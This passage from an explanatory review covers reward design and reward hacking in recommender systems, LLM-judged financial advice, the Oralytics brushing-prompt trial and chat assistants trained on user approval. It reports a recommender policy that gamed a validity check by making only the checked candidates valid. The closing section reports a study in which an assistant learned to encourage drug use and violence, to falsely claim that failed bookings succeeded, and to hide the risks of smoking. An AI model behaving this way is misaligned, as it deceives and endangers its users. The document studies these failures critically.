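### Filling in the missing ratings

Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore added an imputation network, which estimates the probability that a user would have rated an item 4 or 5, the ratings that user studies had linked to satisfaction. Its inputs are two lists of numbers that the policy already uses, one representing the user's history and context and the other representing the item.

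Sharing these lists lets the network benefit from the far larger data set that the policy trains on. The network's training can't alter the lists, so a small and skewed set of survey answers can't distort the policy's representation of users.

Most of the answers were favourable, so a network that predicted satisfaction for every item would have looked accurate. Unfavourable answers were therefore given extra weight in training, and the predictions were then adjusted to match the real proportions. Weights of three or five worked best, and much larger ones made the predictions worse.

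On survey answers held back from training, an item's identity predicted satisfaction better than the time a user spent on it. Information about the user alone predicted satisfaction as well as all the information about the item, and combining the two worked best. Part of the network's accuracy therefore probably comes from recognising which users give generous ratings. That part is of little use to a policy, which chooses items for a given user.

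The reward is the user's real engagement multiplied by the predicted probability of satisfaction. Training starts with engagement alone, because the imputation network's early, nearly random predictions could corrupt the policy. The prediction enters the reward only once the network has learned enough to be useful. The policy learns from logged data with importance weighting, as in Chen and colleagues' YouTube system.

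### Why multiplying is not enough

Suppose one item holds a user for 90 seconds and has a predicted satisfaction of 0.7, while another holds them for 60 seconds and has a predicted satisfaction of 0.9. Multiplying time by predicted satisfaction gives the first item a reward of 63 and the second 54, so the policy still learns to favour the item with the lower predicted satisfaction.

Christakopoulou and colleagues fixed this by setting the reward to zero whenever predicted satisfaction was below 0.75. They call this function a hinge, but it works as a gate, since an item just below the threshold gets no reward. They also tried raising predicted satisfaction to a power above 1, which makes differences in satisfaction count for more. The table compares the three rewards, using a power of 2 as an example.

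| Item | Simple product | Satisfaction squared | Zero below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds at 0.70 | 63 | 44.1 | 0 |
| 60 seconds at 0.90 | 54 | 48.6 | 54 |
| 90 seconds at 0.76 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 68.4 |

In live tests, the simple product reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement. The threshold did considerably better. A higher power slightly improved the simple product but made no significant difference with the threshold.

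Among items that pass the threshold, a long, moderately satisfying one still receives a higher reward than a short, very satisfying one, as the last row of the table shows. Small prediction errors near the threshold also have a large effect, since raising a prediction from 0.74 to 0.76 raises the reward from zero to 68.4. If some users rarely give high ratings, few of their interactions will pass, so the policy may learn less about what suits them.

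### What a month of live testing found

On the platform, several candidate generators pick out possible items, and a ranking model then decides which ones users see. Christakopoulou and colleagues changed the reward of one candidate generator and compared it with the same learner trained on engagement alone. The A/B test ran for over a month on fixed, randomly assigned traffic.

| Outcome | Change |
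|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement (partly predicted) | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement (partly predicted) | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

These effects are small, which is partly to be expected because the ranking model and the other candidate generators stayed the same, and most interactions were probably satisfying already. The platform also seems to have lost little, if any, engagement. If satisfied and unsatisfying engagement make up all engagement, the total rose as long as less than about a fifth of it was unsatisfying to begin with.

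The main metric is weak evidence on its own, because it combines engagement with another model's prediction of satisfaction. This second model has a different architecture and uses considerably different information, so the policy is unlikely to have raised the metric just by exploiting errors specific to the imputation network. But both models predict survey answers, so they probably share any error that comes from the surveys. Christakopoulou and colleagues also found that predicting whether a user was satisfied worked better than predicting the exact rating, and suggest that this may be because the metric's model was trained in a similar way. Some of the gain may therefore come from the similarity between the models rather than from greater user satisfaction.

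The survey answers may also be biased, because people choose whether to respond. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that users answer more often about items they liked. Suppose that 60% of views satisfy the viewer, and that satisfied viewers answer 2.5% of surveys while dissatisfied viewers answer 1.25%. The overall response rate is then 2%, but 75% of the answers are favourable. A network that fits these answers perfectly will give a typical view a score of 0.75, which passes the threshold, instead of the correct score of 0.6.

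This bias does more damage when it varies between items or groups of users than when it is uniform, because a higher threshold would correct a uniform bias. For example, if dissatisfied viewers of one kind of video tend to close the app without answering, that kind of video will pass the threshold while others that satisfy just as many people fail.

Still, response bias affects both sides of an A/B test, so it can't explain the improvement in real survey answers unless the new recommendations changed who answered. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are even better evidence, because the imputation network used none of them. The people who press those buttons are also self-selected, but they are a different sample from the people who answer surveys. All of these measures improved, so users probably did like the new recommendations slightly better. Ratings of recently viewed items can't show whether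 users were better off in the longer run.

### Ranking models as rewards

Christakopoulou and colleagues predict satisfaction only for items that users have engaged with, and they multiply the prediction by the measured engagement. An item whose satisfaction is overestimated therefore produces no reward unless someone engages with it, and the users it disappoints may soon report this in a survey. Many of the generative recommenders of 2025 and 2026 have neither safeguard.

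A generative recommender gives each item a short code, typically of three tokens, and similar items get similar codes. It generates the code of the next item to recommend token by token, much as a language model generates a sentence. This single model replaces the usual sequence of candidate generators and ranking models. At first it learns to reproduce users' past choices, which limits it to imitating the system that recommended those items.

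Developers also use reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of candidates for a user, and a separate ranking model scores each one, for instance by predicting whether the user would click. Training then makes the model more likely to generate candidates that scored above the group's average and less likely to generate those that scored below it. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, generates 512 candidates at a time for 1% of its users, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Users couldn't watch that many, so the ranking model's scores are used in place of their feedback.

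Ranking models learn from items that earlier systems selected to show. Their training data includes little or no feedback on new products, unpopular ones, or unusual matches between a person and an item, all of which a generative model can propose.

A ranking model can be right on average and still mislead the policy. Suppose that users click familiar items 10% of the time and unfamiliar ones 6% of the time. The ranking model scores half of the familiar items at 9% and half at 11%. It has less data on the unfamiliar items, so it scores half of them at 0% and half at 12%. Its average score is correct for both kinds. But a policy that generates whatever scores highest will choose the unfamiliar items scored at 12%. Its average score then rises from 10% to 12%, while the real click rate falls from 10% to 6%. (Chat assistants face a similar risk when another language model judges their replies.)

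### Evidence that the score and the quality come apart

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping recommender at the Chinese retailer JD.com on a ranking model's scores alone. By the end of training, the predicted click score of its top ten items had risen by 9%, but its hit rate (how often the list included the item the user chose next) had fallen from 11.01% to 10.39%. The share of generated codes that matched no product had risen from 0.08% to 0.89%.

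The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Kuaishou's live-streaming service. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that GRPO raised predicted clicks by 1.95% while the hit rate fell from 82.66% to 82.33%.

The hit rate can fall even when recommendations improve. Users could choose only from what the old system showed them, so a new and better recommendation counts as a miss. A version of Yang and colleagues' method that favoured likely clicks lowered the hit rate to 82.29%, but in a two-week live test it raised the click rate by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%.

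Some apparent reward hacking may be the result of unstable training rather than a fault in the ranking model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, trained recommenders on public Amazon data using a fixed ranking model as the reward. Several standard training methods, including GRPO, suffered sudden and lasting drops in hit rate. One cause is that these methods set no firm limit on how much a low-scoring candidate can change the model, so a few bad candidates can dominate an update. A method that sets such a limit, using the same ranking model, raised the hit rate for beauty products from 6.82% to 7.53%.

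Zheng and colleagues also simplified the reward, giving 1 to the five highest-scoring candidates out of 32 and 0 to the rest, so that a greatly inflated score earned no more than a slightly inflated one. But when they rewarded 16 candidates instead of five, the hit rate fell to 6.65%, worse than with no reinforcement learning.

Live tests, such as Kuaishou's, avoid the problem with hit rates. In one experiment, the company's engineers rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view a video. They compared training on candidates generated by the original model with training on candidates generated by the policy as it learned. The second method gives the policy more freedom to search for high scores, and it raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6% relative to the first. Watch time was 6.19% higher than with Kuaishou's older recommender, compared with 5.35% higher under the first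 method. But time spent in the app, one of the company's main measures, was up by 1.56%, compared with 1.51%. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the result to an imperfect reward and calls it "slight reward hacking".

That description seems fair. The score had some value, since people did watch for longer, but most of its rise did not show up in the outcome the company cared about. When the engineers switched to a reward model that combined views, likes, comments and other signals, reinforcement learning increased watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed by 0.2% to 0.7%.

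A clearer case of hacking involved a reward meant to fix a technical fault. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that the model generated matched no real video. The engineers then rewarded valid codes, but at first checked only the five most probable of 128 candidates. Those five soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. The policy had learned to produce valid codes only among the candidates being checked. When the engineers checked five random candidates instead, overall validity rose to 95% and stayed there, and watch time increased by 0.30%.

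The engineers also noticed that without extra filtering the system showed many more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's material. Whenever the share of such videos exceeded a set limit, they multiplied the reward for them by a factor below 1. This cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% without a noticeable loss of watch time. It worked because the engineers had spotted the problem and could identify the videos.

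### Using the ranking model only where it helps

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose AdaGRPO, which keeps the ranking model but does not use it in most cases. They first tested whether the ranking model improved on the generative model's own ordering. For each test user, they had the generative model produce 50 candidates and compared where each model ranked the item the user had actually chosen. On average, the ranking model moved that item up by only half a place, from 15.8 to 15.3. With 128 candidates, it moved the item slightly down.

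The average combines moves up and down the ranking. In the 42% of cases where the generative model had ranked the chosen item outside its top third, the ranking model moved it up from about 30th to about 19th. These figures imply that it moved the item down by seven or eight places in the remaining cases.

Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Cases picked because one ordering did badly will look better under almost any other ordering. Shuffling the 50 candidates at random would put the chosen item at about 25th on average, an apparent gain of 5 places. The ranking model ranks it 6 or 7 places higher than that, so it adds information in hard cases, but less than the raw comparison suggests.

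AdaGRPO always trains the model to reproduce users' real choices. It adds the ranking model's reward for a particular case only if two conditions hold:

- The generative model ranks the item that the user chose outside its top third, so there is something to improve.
- The ranking model puts the chosen item in its top third and puts five irrelevant items, generated for other users, in its bottom tenth.

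In the preliminary check, about 12% of cases met both conditions. The table gives results at the end of training.

| Training | Hit rate (top 10) | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Users' choices only | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Ranking model's reward only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Both, in a fixed mixture | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| Reward added in hard cases | 11.48% | 0.31% |
| Reward added in hard cases if the ranking model passes its test | 11.63% | 0.27% |

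Most of the gain over the fixed mixture comes from restricting the reward to hard cases. Testing the ranking model adds only 0.15 percentage points. Applying the reward to a random 12% of cases would have shown whether the choice of cases matters or whether less reinforcement learning is simply better. The breakdown by difficulty is puzzling because AdaGRPO's advantage over the fixed mixture averages about 0.05 percentage points across five equal groups of test cases, but the overall figures differ by 0.57.

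The test of the ranking model is also limited, because it only checks whether the model can identify an item the user was shown and chose, the kind of item it was trained on. A model could pass and still overrate an unfamiliar candidate in the same group.

In a live test lasting about a week, AdaGRPO raised product page views by 0.43%, click-through by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. The fixed mixture had shown no significant change on these measures in an earlier test. Xu and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the two results directly, because the tests ran in different weeks against different versions of the production system.

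Xu and colleagues also haven't shown that AdaGRPO still works with more training. They used only one week of data, about 175,000 user histories, partly because standard GRPO began to exploit the ranking model when trained on more. They say a robust remedy is still in development.

Yang and colleagues keep the ranking signal out of the generative model's training altogether. Their system applies it only when choosing each token j of a recommendation, by ranking the options on

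log P(j) + R(j)/β

where P(j) is the generative model's probability, R(j) is the log-odds of a click or other desired response as predicted by a reward model, and β sets how much the original model counts. Suppose that the generative model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.3, while the reward model predicts a 5% chance of a click after A and 15% after B. With β = 1 the system prefers B, and with β = 4 it prefers A. On public data, moderate values worked best, and results got worse when the reward dominated. Engineers can change β or switch to a different reward without retraining the generative model, so a bad choice is quick to reverse. But a mistaken reward model still misleads the system while it is in use.

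### Replacing the ranking model with recorded behaviour

Another team at JD.com removed the ranking model from training. In *OxygenREC-v2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a ranking model scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably, so a policy can raise its score without recommending anything better. They trace the problem to the first stage of training, in which the generative model learns which items people engaged with but not whether they clicked on them, added them to the cart or bought them. Developers then need a ranking model to supply that information.

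From the start of training, OxygenREC-v2 uses an extra token to specify the target behaviour and gives more weight to purchases than to clicks. In the second stage, the model generates several recommendations and gets a reward for each token that matches the item the user went on to choose. Early tokens carry more weight because they determine the item's broad category.

Exact matches are rare, so the system also learns from a "teacher", which is the same model but is also given up to two items that the user engaged with later. The ordinary model learns to imitate the teacher's predictions without those items. Imitating the teacher only at the tokens where it was most or least certain worked better than imitating it at every token.

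| Training | Hit rate (top 1) | Hit rate (top 128) | Hit rate (top 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of the older model | 4.62% | 33.08% | 43.24% |
| The same, then a ranking model as reward | 5.54% | 33.89% | 43.09% |
| OxygenREC-v2 | 5.64% | 33.76% | 44.14% |

These results give only limited support to Tang and colleagues' diagnosis, although they read them as evidence for it. The ranking model achieved about 90% of OxygenREC-v2's improvement in the top position and did slightly better on the top 128. Its only real failure was on the top 512, where it fell just short of the older model. The comparison also favours OxygenREC-v2, because its reward and the hit rate both measure agreement with recorded choices. Much of OxygenREC-v2's gain has little to do with rewards, since a version given only further supervised training reached 5.52% in the top position and 43.65% in the top 512.

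The live results have a similar problem. Conversion rose by 1.6% to 4.4% on five parts of JD.com's site, but those tests covered the changes to the first stage of training. The new reward and the teacher went live only on the product pages. Sales value there rose by 4.25% (p = 0.048), but conversion and clicks did not change significantly. With three outcomes tested, one barely significant result could easily be due to chance.

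Rewarding the policy for matching recorded choices protects it from a ranking model's errors, but it also brings back the limits of the log, since a good item that the old system never showed can't earn a match. It also treats a purchase as the best outcome. That suits a shop, but a purchase is weak evidence that the buyer was glad of it later.

### Rewarding what users do with new recommendations

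Once Kuaishou's generative system was serving a quarter of the company's traffic, Kuaishou could train it on users' reactions to its own recommendations. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter count as successes, videos that the user marks as disliked count as failures, and training ignores the rest.

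Training on users' reactions to OneRec's own recommendations made a large difference. When the new system learned only from the older pipeline's recommendations, watch time on the main app rose by 1.05% relative to the first version of OneRec, but comments fell by 4.98% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.90%. When the training data included OneRec's own recommendations, watch time rose by 0.65%, comments by 6.39% and videos viewed by 0.72%. The amount of training data was about the same in both cases.

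Rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking, as the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* states, but only the kind that exploits a reward model's mistakes. Playing time is still a proxy for satisfaction, and compulsive viewing also increases it.

Kuaishou also compared this reward directly with a reward model, again measuring changes on the main app relative to the first version of OneRec.

| Reward | Time in app | Likes | Comments |
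|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.27% | +6.55% | +15.47% |
| Users' reactions | +0.30% | +2.44% | +0.94% |
| Both | +0.28% | +7.01% | +8.76% |

Each reward mostly improved what it measured. The reward model combined many kinds of engagement, while the reward based on users' reactions mainly measured playing time. The test therefore can't show which reward was more open to hacking, and none of these outcomes measures whether people were satisfied.

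The version Kuaishou deployed used only users' reactions. In a separate test on 1% of traffic, in which the new system handled every request, likes, comments and similar responses rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%. Views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on its lighter version. One likely reason is that a video nobody has watched has no reactions to learn from. The reward would not have reflected this loss, because it measures how long people watch, regardless of whose videos they see.

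## Setting rewards for advisers: finance, health coaching and chat assistants

Viewers usually know within minutes if a video is bad, but people who ask whether to raise prices, switch pension funds or ignore chest pain often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, which is why they ask. The result may take months or years to appear, and even then it is hard to say how much the advice contributed.

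People rate a video after watching it, but they mostly rate advice before acting on it. Their ratings of advice therefore reflect how convincing or welcome it was, and a policy trained on those ratings can learn to be convincing and welcome. For this reason, some developers have tried other rewards, such as another model's assessment or a behaviour that sensors can record within hours. Chat companies have also trained on users' approval.

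### Conflicts of interest in automated financial advice

Human financial advisers have long known more than their clients. Those who earn commission can recommend expensive products, and few clients can check the advice (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025). *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* cites a study of Canadian households in which the adviser's characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' own risk tolerance, age or investment horizon. Advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, some 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds.

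If investments return 5% a year before costs, $100,000 grows over 20 years to about $164,000 at the higher cost and about $219,000 at the lower one. In the first year the difference is only $1,500, which ordinary market movements easily hide, so a satisfaction survey at that point would probably not detect it.

A robo-adviser is a program that asks clients about their goals and attitude to risk, builds a portfolio and keeps it in balance. Many charge a percentage of the client's assets instead of earning commission, which removes one conflict of interest. Feng and colleagues list several others. The operator may favour its own funds, earn money from how it routes orders or from lending out securities, share revenue with affiliated firms, or design its questionnaire to sell premium services.

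Clients usually can't see these conflicts of interest. If an operator trains a policy on revenue, or on how many clients accept its recommendations, the policy can learn to exploit the conflicts without being told to. Client ratings offer little protection, because a client who doesn't know about a hidden fee won't rate the advice lower because of it.

Ratings are more useful for things that clients do know. In *PreFER* (2026), Wang and Wong propose a robo-adviser that learns how much risk a client will accept. The program describes an investment in terms of possible gains and losses, the client scores it, and the program updates its estimate and repeats the process. They prove that, for a standard family of preferences, the probability of making an acceptable recommendation approaches 1 as the interactions continue, even if the scores contain errors.

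The client scores each investment before seeing how it turns out, and the method takes the adviser's market forecast as given. Suppose the program presents an investment as having a 60% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing $800, an average gain of $280. If the real chance of a gain is 45%, the average gain is only $10. The client's score measures how much they like the investment as described, so a high score is no evidence that the forecast is right.

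### Intuit's eleven-point judge

*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intuit, the company behind the accounting program QuickBooks, trained a language model to advise businesses. The model reads a summary of a business's finances, including its revenue, costs, suppliers and recent trends. It then recommends one way to raise gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the goods sold) and gives its reasoning and the expected impact.

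The researchers had no correct answers to train on. Training the model on owners' past decisions would have taught it their mistakes, and expert advice was too expensive to collect at scale. They therefore used GRPO, the method generative recommenders use. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 12 candidate recommendations for each business, and a judge scores them.

The judge is another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which answers yes or no to eleven criteria.

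| Aspect | What the recommendation must do |
|---|---|
| Safety (gate) | Avoid significant harm to the business |
| Specificity | Cite a number from the records; name a particular supplier, account or item |
| Actionability | Be ready to carry out without further analysis |
| Grounding | Take all its facts from the records |
| Reasoning | Identify a pattern that isn't obvious; acknowledge the main risk |
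| Impact | Put a figure on the expected impact; base it on the records; get its direction right |
| Relevance | Target something that can noticeably change gross profit |

If the judge considers the advice safe, the reward is the share of the other ten criteria that the advice meets, minus a penalty for long reasoning. The penalty starts at a soft limit and rises to a maximum of 0.2. Unsafe advice gets zero for quality, and output that the software can't read gets −0.5.

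In early runs, the model's reasoning grew until its output was no longer in a readable format, so the researchers added a length penalty. The policy also drifted from the original model, so they added a KL penalty for distance from it.

The reward oddly penalises unreadable output more than advice the judge considers harmful, which scores no lower than −0.2. It also deducts a point if the policy tells the owner to do further analysis, such as finding out why a product's margin fell before changing anything. This incentive is questionable, since more analysis is sometimes the best advice.

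Most of the criteria concern how the model presents and supports its advice. A recommendation to drop an expensive supplier could name the supplier, quantify the saving and acknowledge a risk, yet still drive away customers who came for that supplier's goods. The judge would have to spot this problem using the same records as the model. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained by an AI judge learns from one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

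Ben Shoham and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 businesses held out of training, with five attempts for each. Its average score rose from 8.457 to 9.514 out of 10, higher than those of four commercial models that have since been replaced by newer ones. They treat this only as evidence that training achieved its objective, because the judge that scored the test had also supplied the training reward.

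### A causal audit with a doubly robust estimator

The researchers also built an audit to check the quality of the advice without using the judge. It relies on records of what businesses did and how their gross profit changed from year to year.

1. For each action in a catalogue of 60, such as a price rise might be, one model predicts the probability that a business would take it. Another predicts the business's growth with and without the action.
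2. A doubly robust estimator combines these predictions with what happened.
3. The researchers average the estimates for each action within ten bands of businesses that were about equally likely to take it. They discard bands with too little data. Enough data existed for 49 actions.
4. A separate language model matches each new recommendation to an action. The recommendation then receives the average for that action and the business's band.

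For each business in the records, the estimator calculates

φ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + A(Y − μ₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − e)

Here Y is actual growth, and A is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if it didn't. The predicted probability of taking the action is e, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted growth with and without it. The first bracket is the predicted effect, and the other two terms correct it using the prediction errors.

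The estimator is "doubly robust" because it needs only one of the two models to be right. Suppose 20 out of 100 similar businesses raised their prices. Their gross profit grew by 8% on average, while gross profit at the other 80 grew by 5%, so the correct estimate of the price rise's effect is 3 percentage points.

- The growth model is wrong and predicts 10% with a price rise and 5% without, an effect of 5 points. The 20 businesses that raised prices fell short of the prediction by 2 points on average. With the correct probability of 0.2, each error counts five times, so the correction is 20 × 5 × (−2)/100 = −2 points. The estimate is 5 − 2 = 3.
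- The growth model is right, but the probability model predicts 0.4 instead of 0.2. The growth errors average zero, so the wrong weights make no difference and the estimate is still 3.
- Both models are wrong in these ways. The correction is then only 20 × 2.5 × (−2)/100 = −1, and the estimate is 4.

The table compares the judge's scores with the audit. "Lift" is the average estimated effect on yearly gross-profit growth, so a lift of 0.0228 is about 2.3 percentage points if growth is expressed as a fraction.

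| Model | Judge's score | Estimated lift | Advice with a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 9.514 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.365 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.982 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.949 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.712 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Base model, before training | 8.457 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

The trained model ranked first on both the judge's scores and the audit. Among the other five models, the base model ranked last on the judge's scores and first in the audit. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge, ranked second on its own scores and last in the audit. The rank correlation between the two measures for these five is −0.3. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support choosing an adviser by the judge's score.

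Training increased the lift by 34%, which is some evidence that the model did more than learn to get good ratings from the judge. But only about a quarter of the final lift came from training. The base model's lift was already 1.6 times that of the best commercial model, and training raised it to 2.2 times.

The share of advice with a negative estimate fell from 19.4% to 15.5%, which Ben Shoham and colleagues take as evidence that the safety gate works. That is plausible, but they compare the base model with a model trained on the whole reward, so the other criteria, such as relevance, could also have produced the improvement.

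### Why a trial would be stronger evidence

None of the businesses in the audit received the model's advice. The audit estimates what happened to businesses that chose actions similar to those it recommended, but for their own reasons, and the records may omit some of those reasons.

Suppose most of the 20 businesses that raised their prices did so because a local competitor had closed, and they would have grown by 8% anyway. The price rise then had no effect, but the estimator still gives an effect of 3 points. Double robustness protects against a bad model of the recorded data, but it can't correct for the competitor's closure if that was never recorded.

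Matching advice to a catalogue also loses detail. If the catalogue has a single entry for price rises, "raise the price of your best-selling item by 3%" and "double all your prices" receive the same value for businesses in the same band. Each effect is relative to taking some other action in the catalogue, so a positive figure doesn't show that the action is better than doing nothing. The audit also excludes advice that matches nothing in the catalogue, which helps any model whose worst advice is unusual.

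The narrow confidence intervals, such as ±0.0017 for the trained model, reflect only variation between five runs that all used the same table of effects, so they don't account for these problems. If the table overestimates the effect of one common action, a model that often recommends it will look good in every run.

A trial could randomly assign willing businesses to receive advice from the trained model, another model or nobody, and compare their results a year later. Random assignment would balance the unrecorded reasons across the groups. It would also test the actual advice, and count the owners who ignored it. But gross profit would still be a proxy because it leaves out operating expenses, so a costly advertising campaign can raise it and leave the business poorer.

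### A cost for prompts in the Oralytics trial

In health coaching, sensors can sometimes record the targeted behaviour within hours of the advice. The main difficulty is that each message can make people less responsive to the next.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, faced this problem in Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decides whether to send each person a prompt that encourages good brushing. An electric toothbrush then records the result:

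brushing quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180

Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and the maximum stops the algorithm from gaining by getting people to brush for longer and longer. The researchers left how evenly people brush the four quarters of the mouth out of the score, because the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of pilot sessions. Someone who brushes only their front teeth for two minutes can therefore get a good score.

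With only 140 noisy decisions per person, the researchers didn't expect to have enough data for an algorithm that plans ahead. They used a contextual bandit, which considers only the immediate result. If prompts help slightly at first, an ordinary bandit will keep sending them even as people stop paying attention. So the researchers subtracted a cost from the reward whenever the algorithm sent a prompt:

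cost = ξ₁ × [brushes well and had many prompts] + ξ₂ × [had very many prompts]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. "Brushes well" means an average quality above 111 over the past week. "Many" means prompts on more than about half of recent occasions, and "very many" means more than about 80%. The averages give more weight to recent days. The first term reflects a belief that good brushers lose patience sooner.

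In 2022 the researchers planned to set both weights to 100 but intended to revisit them before the trial.

| Person | Prompts on recent occasions | Cost of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Poor brusher | 60% | 0 |
| Good brusher | 60% | 100 |
| Poor brusher | 85% | 100 |
| Good brusher | 85% | 200 |

If a prompt carries a penalty of 100, it has to add more than 100 seconds of good brushing to be worthwhile. At 200 it can never be worthwhile, because the maximum score is 180. The algorithm learns a simpler, linear approximation from the rewards it receives instead of applying these thresholds as rules.

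The researchers trusted their measure of brushing but added this penalty because they knew the bandit couldn't predict fatigue. Its purpose therefore differs from that of penalties designed to stop a policy exploiting a faulty measure. The penalty is a rough estimate of the future brushing that a prompt puts at risk, which a planning algorithm could learn for itself with enough data.

To tune the weights, Trella and colleagues simulated people using brushing records from 13 real users. None of those users had received prompts, so the researchers had to assume how much prompts would help. They also assumed that too many prompts would reduce the effect of later ones by 20%, by half or completely, and that people would recover after a week if the algorithm sent fewer prompts. They then ran 100 simulated trials of 72 people for each of many combinations of weights.

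They judged each combination by brushing quality alone, without subtracting the cost term. This is good practice, because otherwise changing the weights would also change the measure of success. Leaving out the cost term gave the worst results in every version, both for the average person and for the person at the 25th percentile. Higher costs worked better when fatigue was more severe. When fatigue was mild, the extra cost for good brushers did not help.

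The test was partly circular, since the simulated people tired of prompts at the same thresholds that triggered the penalty. It shows that a penalty helps if fatigue works roughly as the designers imagined. The evidence from real people is less clear. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) reports that prompts to be physically active had diminishing returns later in the study. Message fatigue could explain that, but so could people forming a habit and no longer needing reminders.

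### What the deployed trial showed

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants recruited from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that it used the cost formula above. The algorithm learned one shared policy from all participants' data. It also kept some randomness in each decision so that researchers could later compare sending a prompt with not sending one.

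In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined what the algorithm had learned from the 72 participants with usable data. An algorithm that acts partly at random can appear to discover patterns that don't exist. To check for this, the researchers chose 16 situations. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no advantage in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial.

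- In the evening, for people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before, the algorithm learned that prompts were worth sending. The simulations suggest that this finding was real.
- In the morning, for people who brushed almost ideally, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app, it learned that prompts were not worth sending. This also appears to be real.
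- In the morning, for people who brushed poorly, had received prompts 45% of the time and hadn't opened the app, it seemed to learn that prompts helped. The simulations produced similar patterns, so this was probably chance.

The algorithm learned from rewards after a penalty for sending messages had been subtracted, so a message it found not worth sending may still have affected brushing. All participants had the same reward design, so the trial also can't show whether the penalty prevented fatigue.

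These results also don't show that people's brushing improved. According to its registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the trial's main aim was to compare the effects of sending and not sending a prompt. The outcome was a brushing score that takes into account coverage of all four quarters of the mouth, which the reward leaves out. Trella and colleagues left that comparison to a separate analysis planned in advance.

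The app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times that participants gave before the trial, so the reward could not have fixed poor timing. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), divided the records of 69 participants into half-day windows, 34.3% of which included a prompt. In 47.6% of the windows with both a prompt and brushing, people had brushed before the prompt.

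A prompt that arrives after a session is over can't improve it, so counting that session as a result of the prompt would make prompts look less effective than they are. The algorithm couldn't correct this because it chose whether to send a prompt, but not when.

In a follow-up trial, the app predicts each person's brushing time and schedules the prompt somewhat earlier, allowing more time when the prediction is uncertain. In early data from 20 participants, brushing followed within three hours of the scheduled time in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times participants supplied themselves. Within one hour, the figures were 19.1% and 26.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gullapalli and colleagues compared only timing, so the results don't show whether people brushed better.

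Ordinary software faults also affected the trial. Staff noticed early on that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm was working correctly, but another part of the system had sent some participants blank schedules. Checks for the algorithm assigning too many or too few prompts never found a problem. A review of only the algorithm's decisions would have missed the fault.

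### Training a chat assistant on users' approval

Chat assistants answer questions on almost any subject, so no sensor or catalogue of actions can measure the results. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide feedback on every subject at almost no cost. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what an assistant can learn from this feedback.

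The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this in four settings.

- In therapy-like conversations, users said they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The assistant learned to encourage them and sometimes offered practical tips.
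- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant reported it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. This is user tampering, because the assistant gained approval by changing what the user did.
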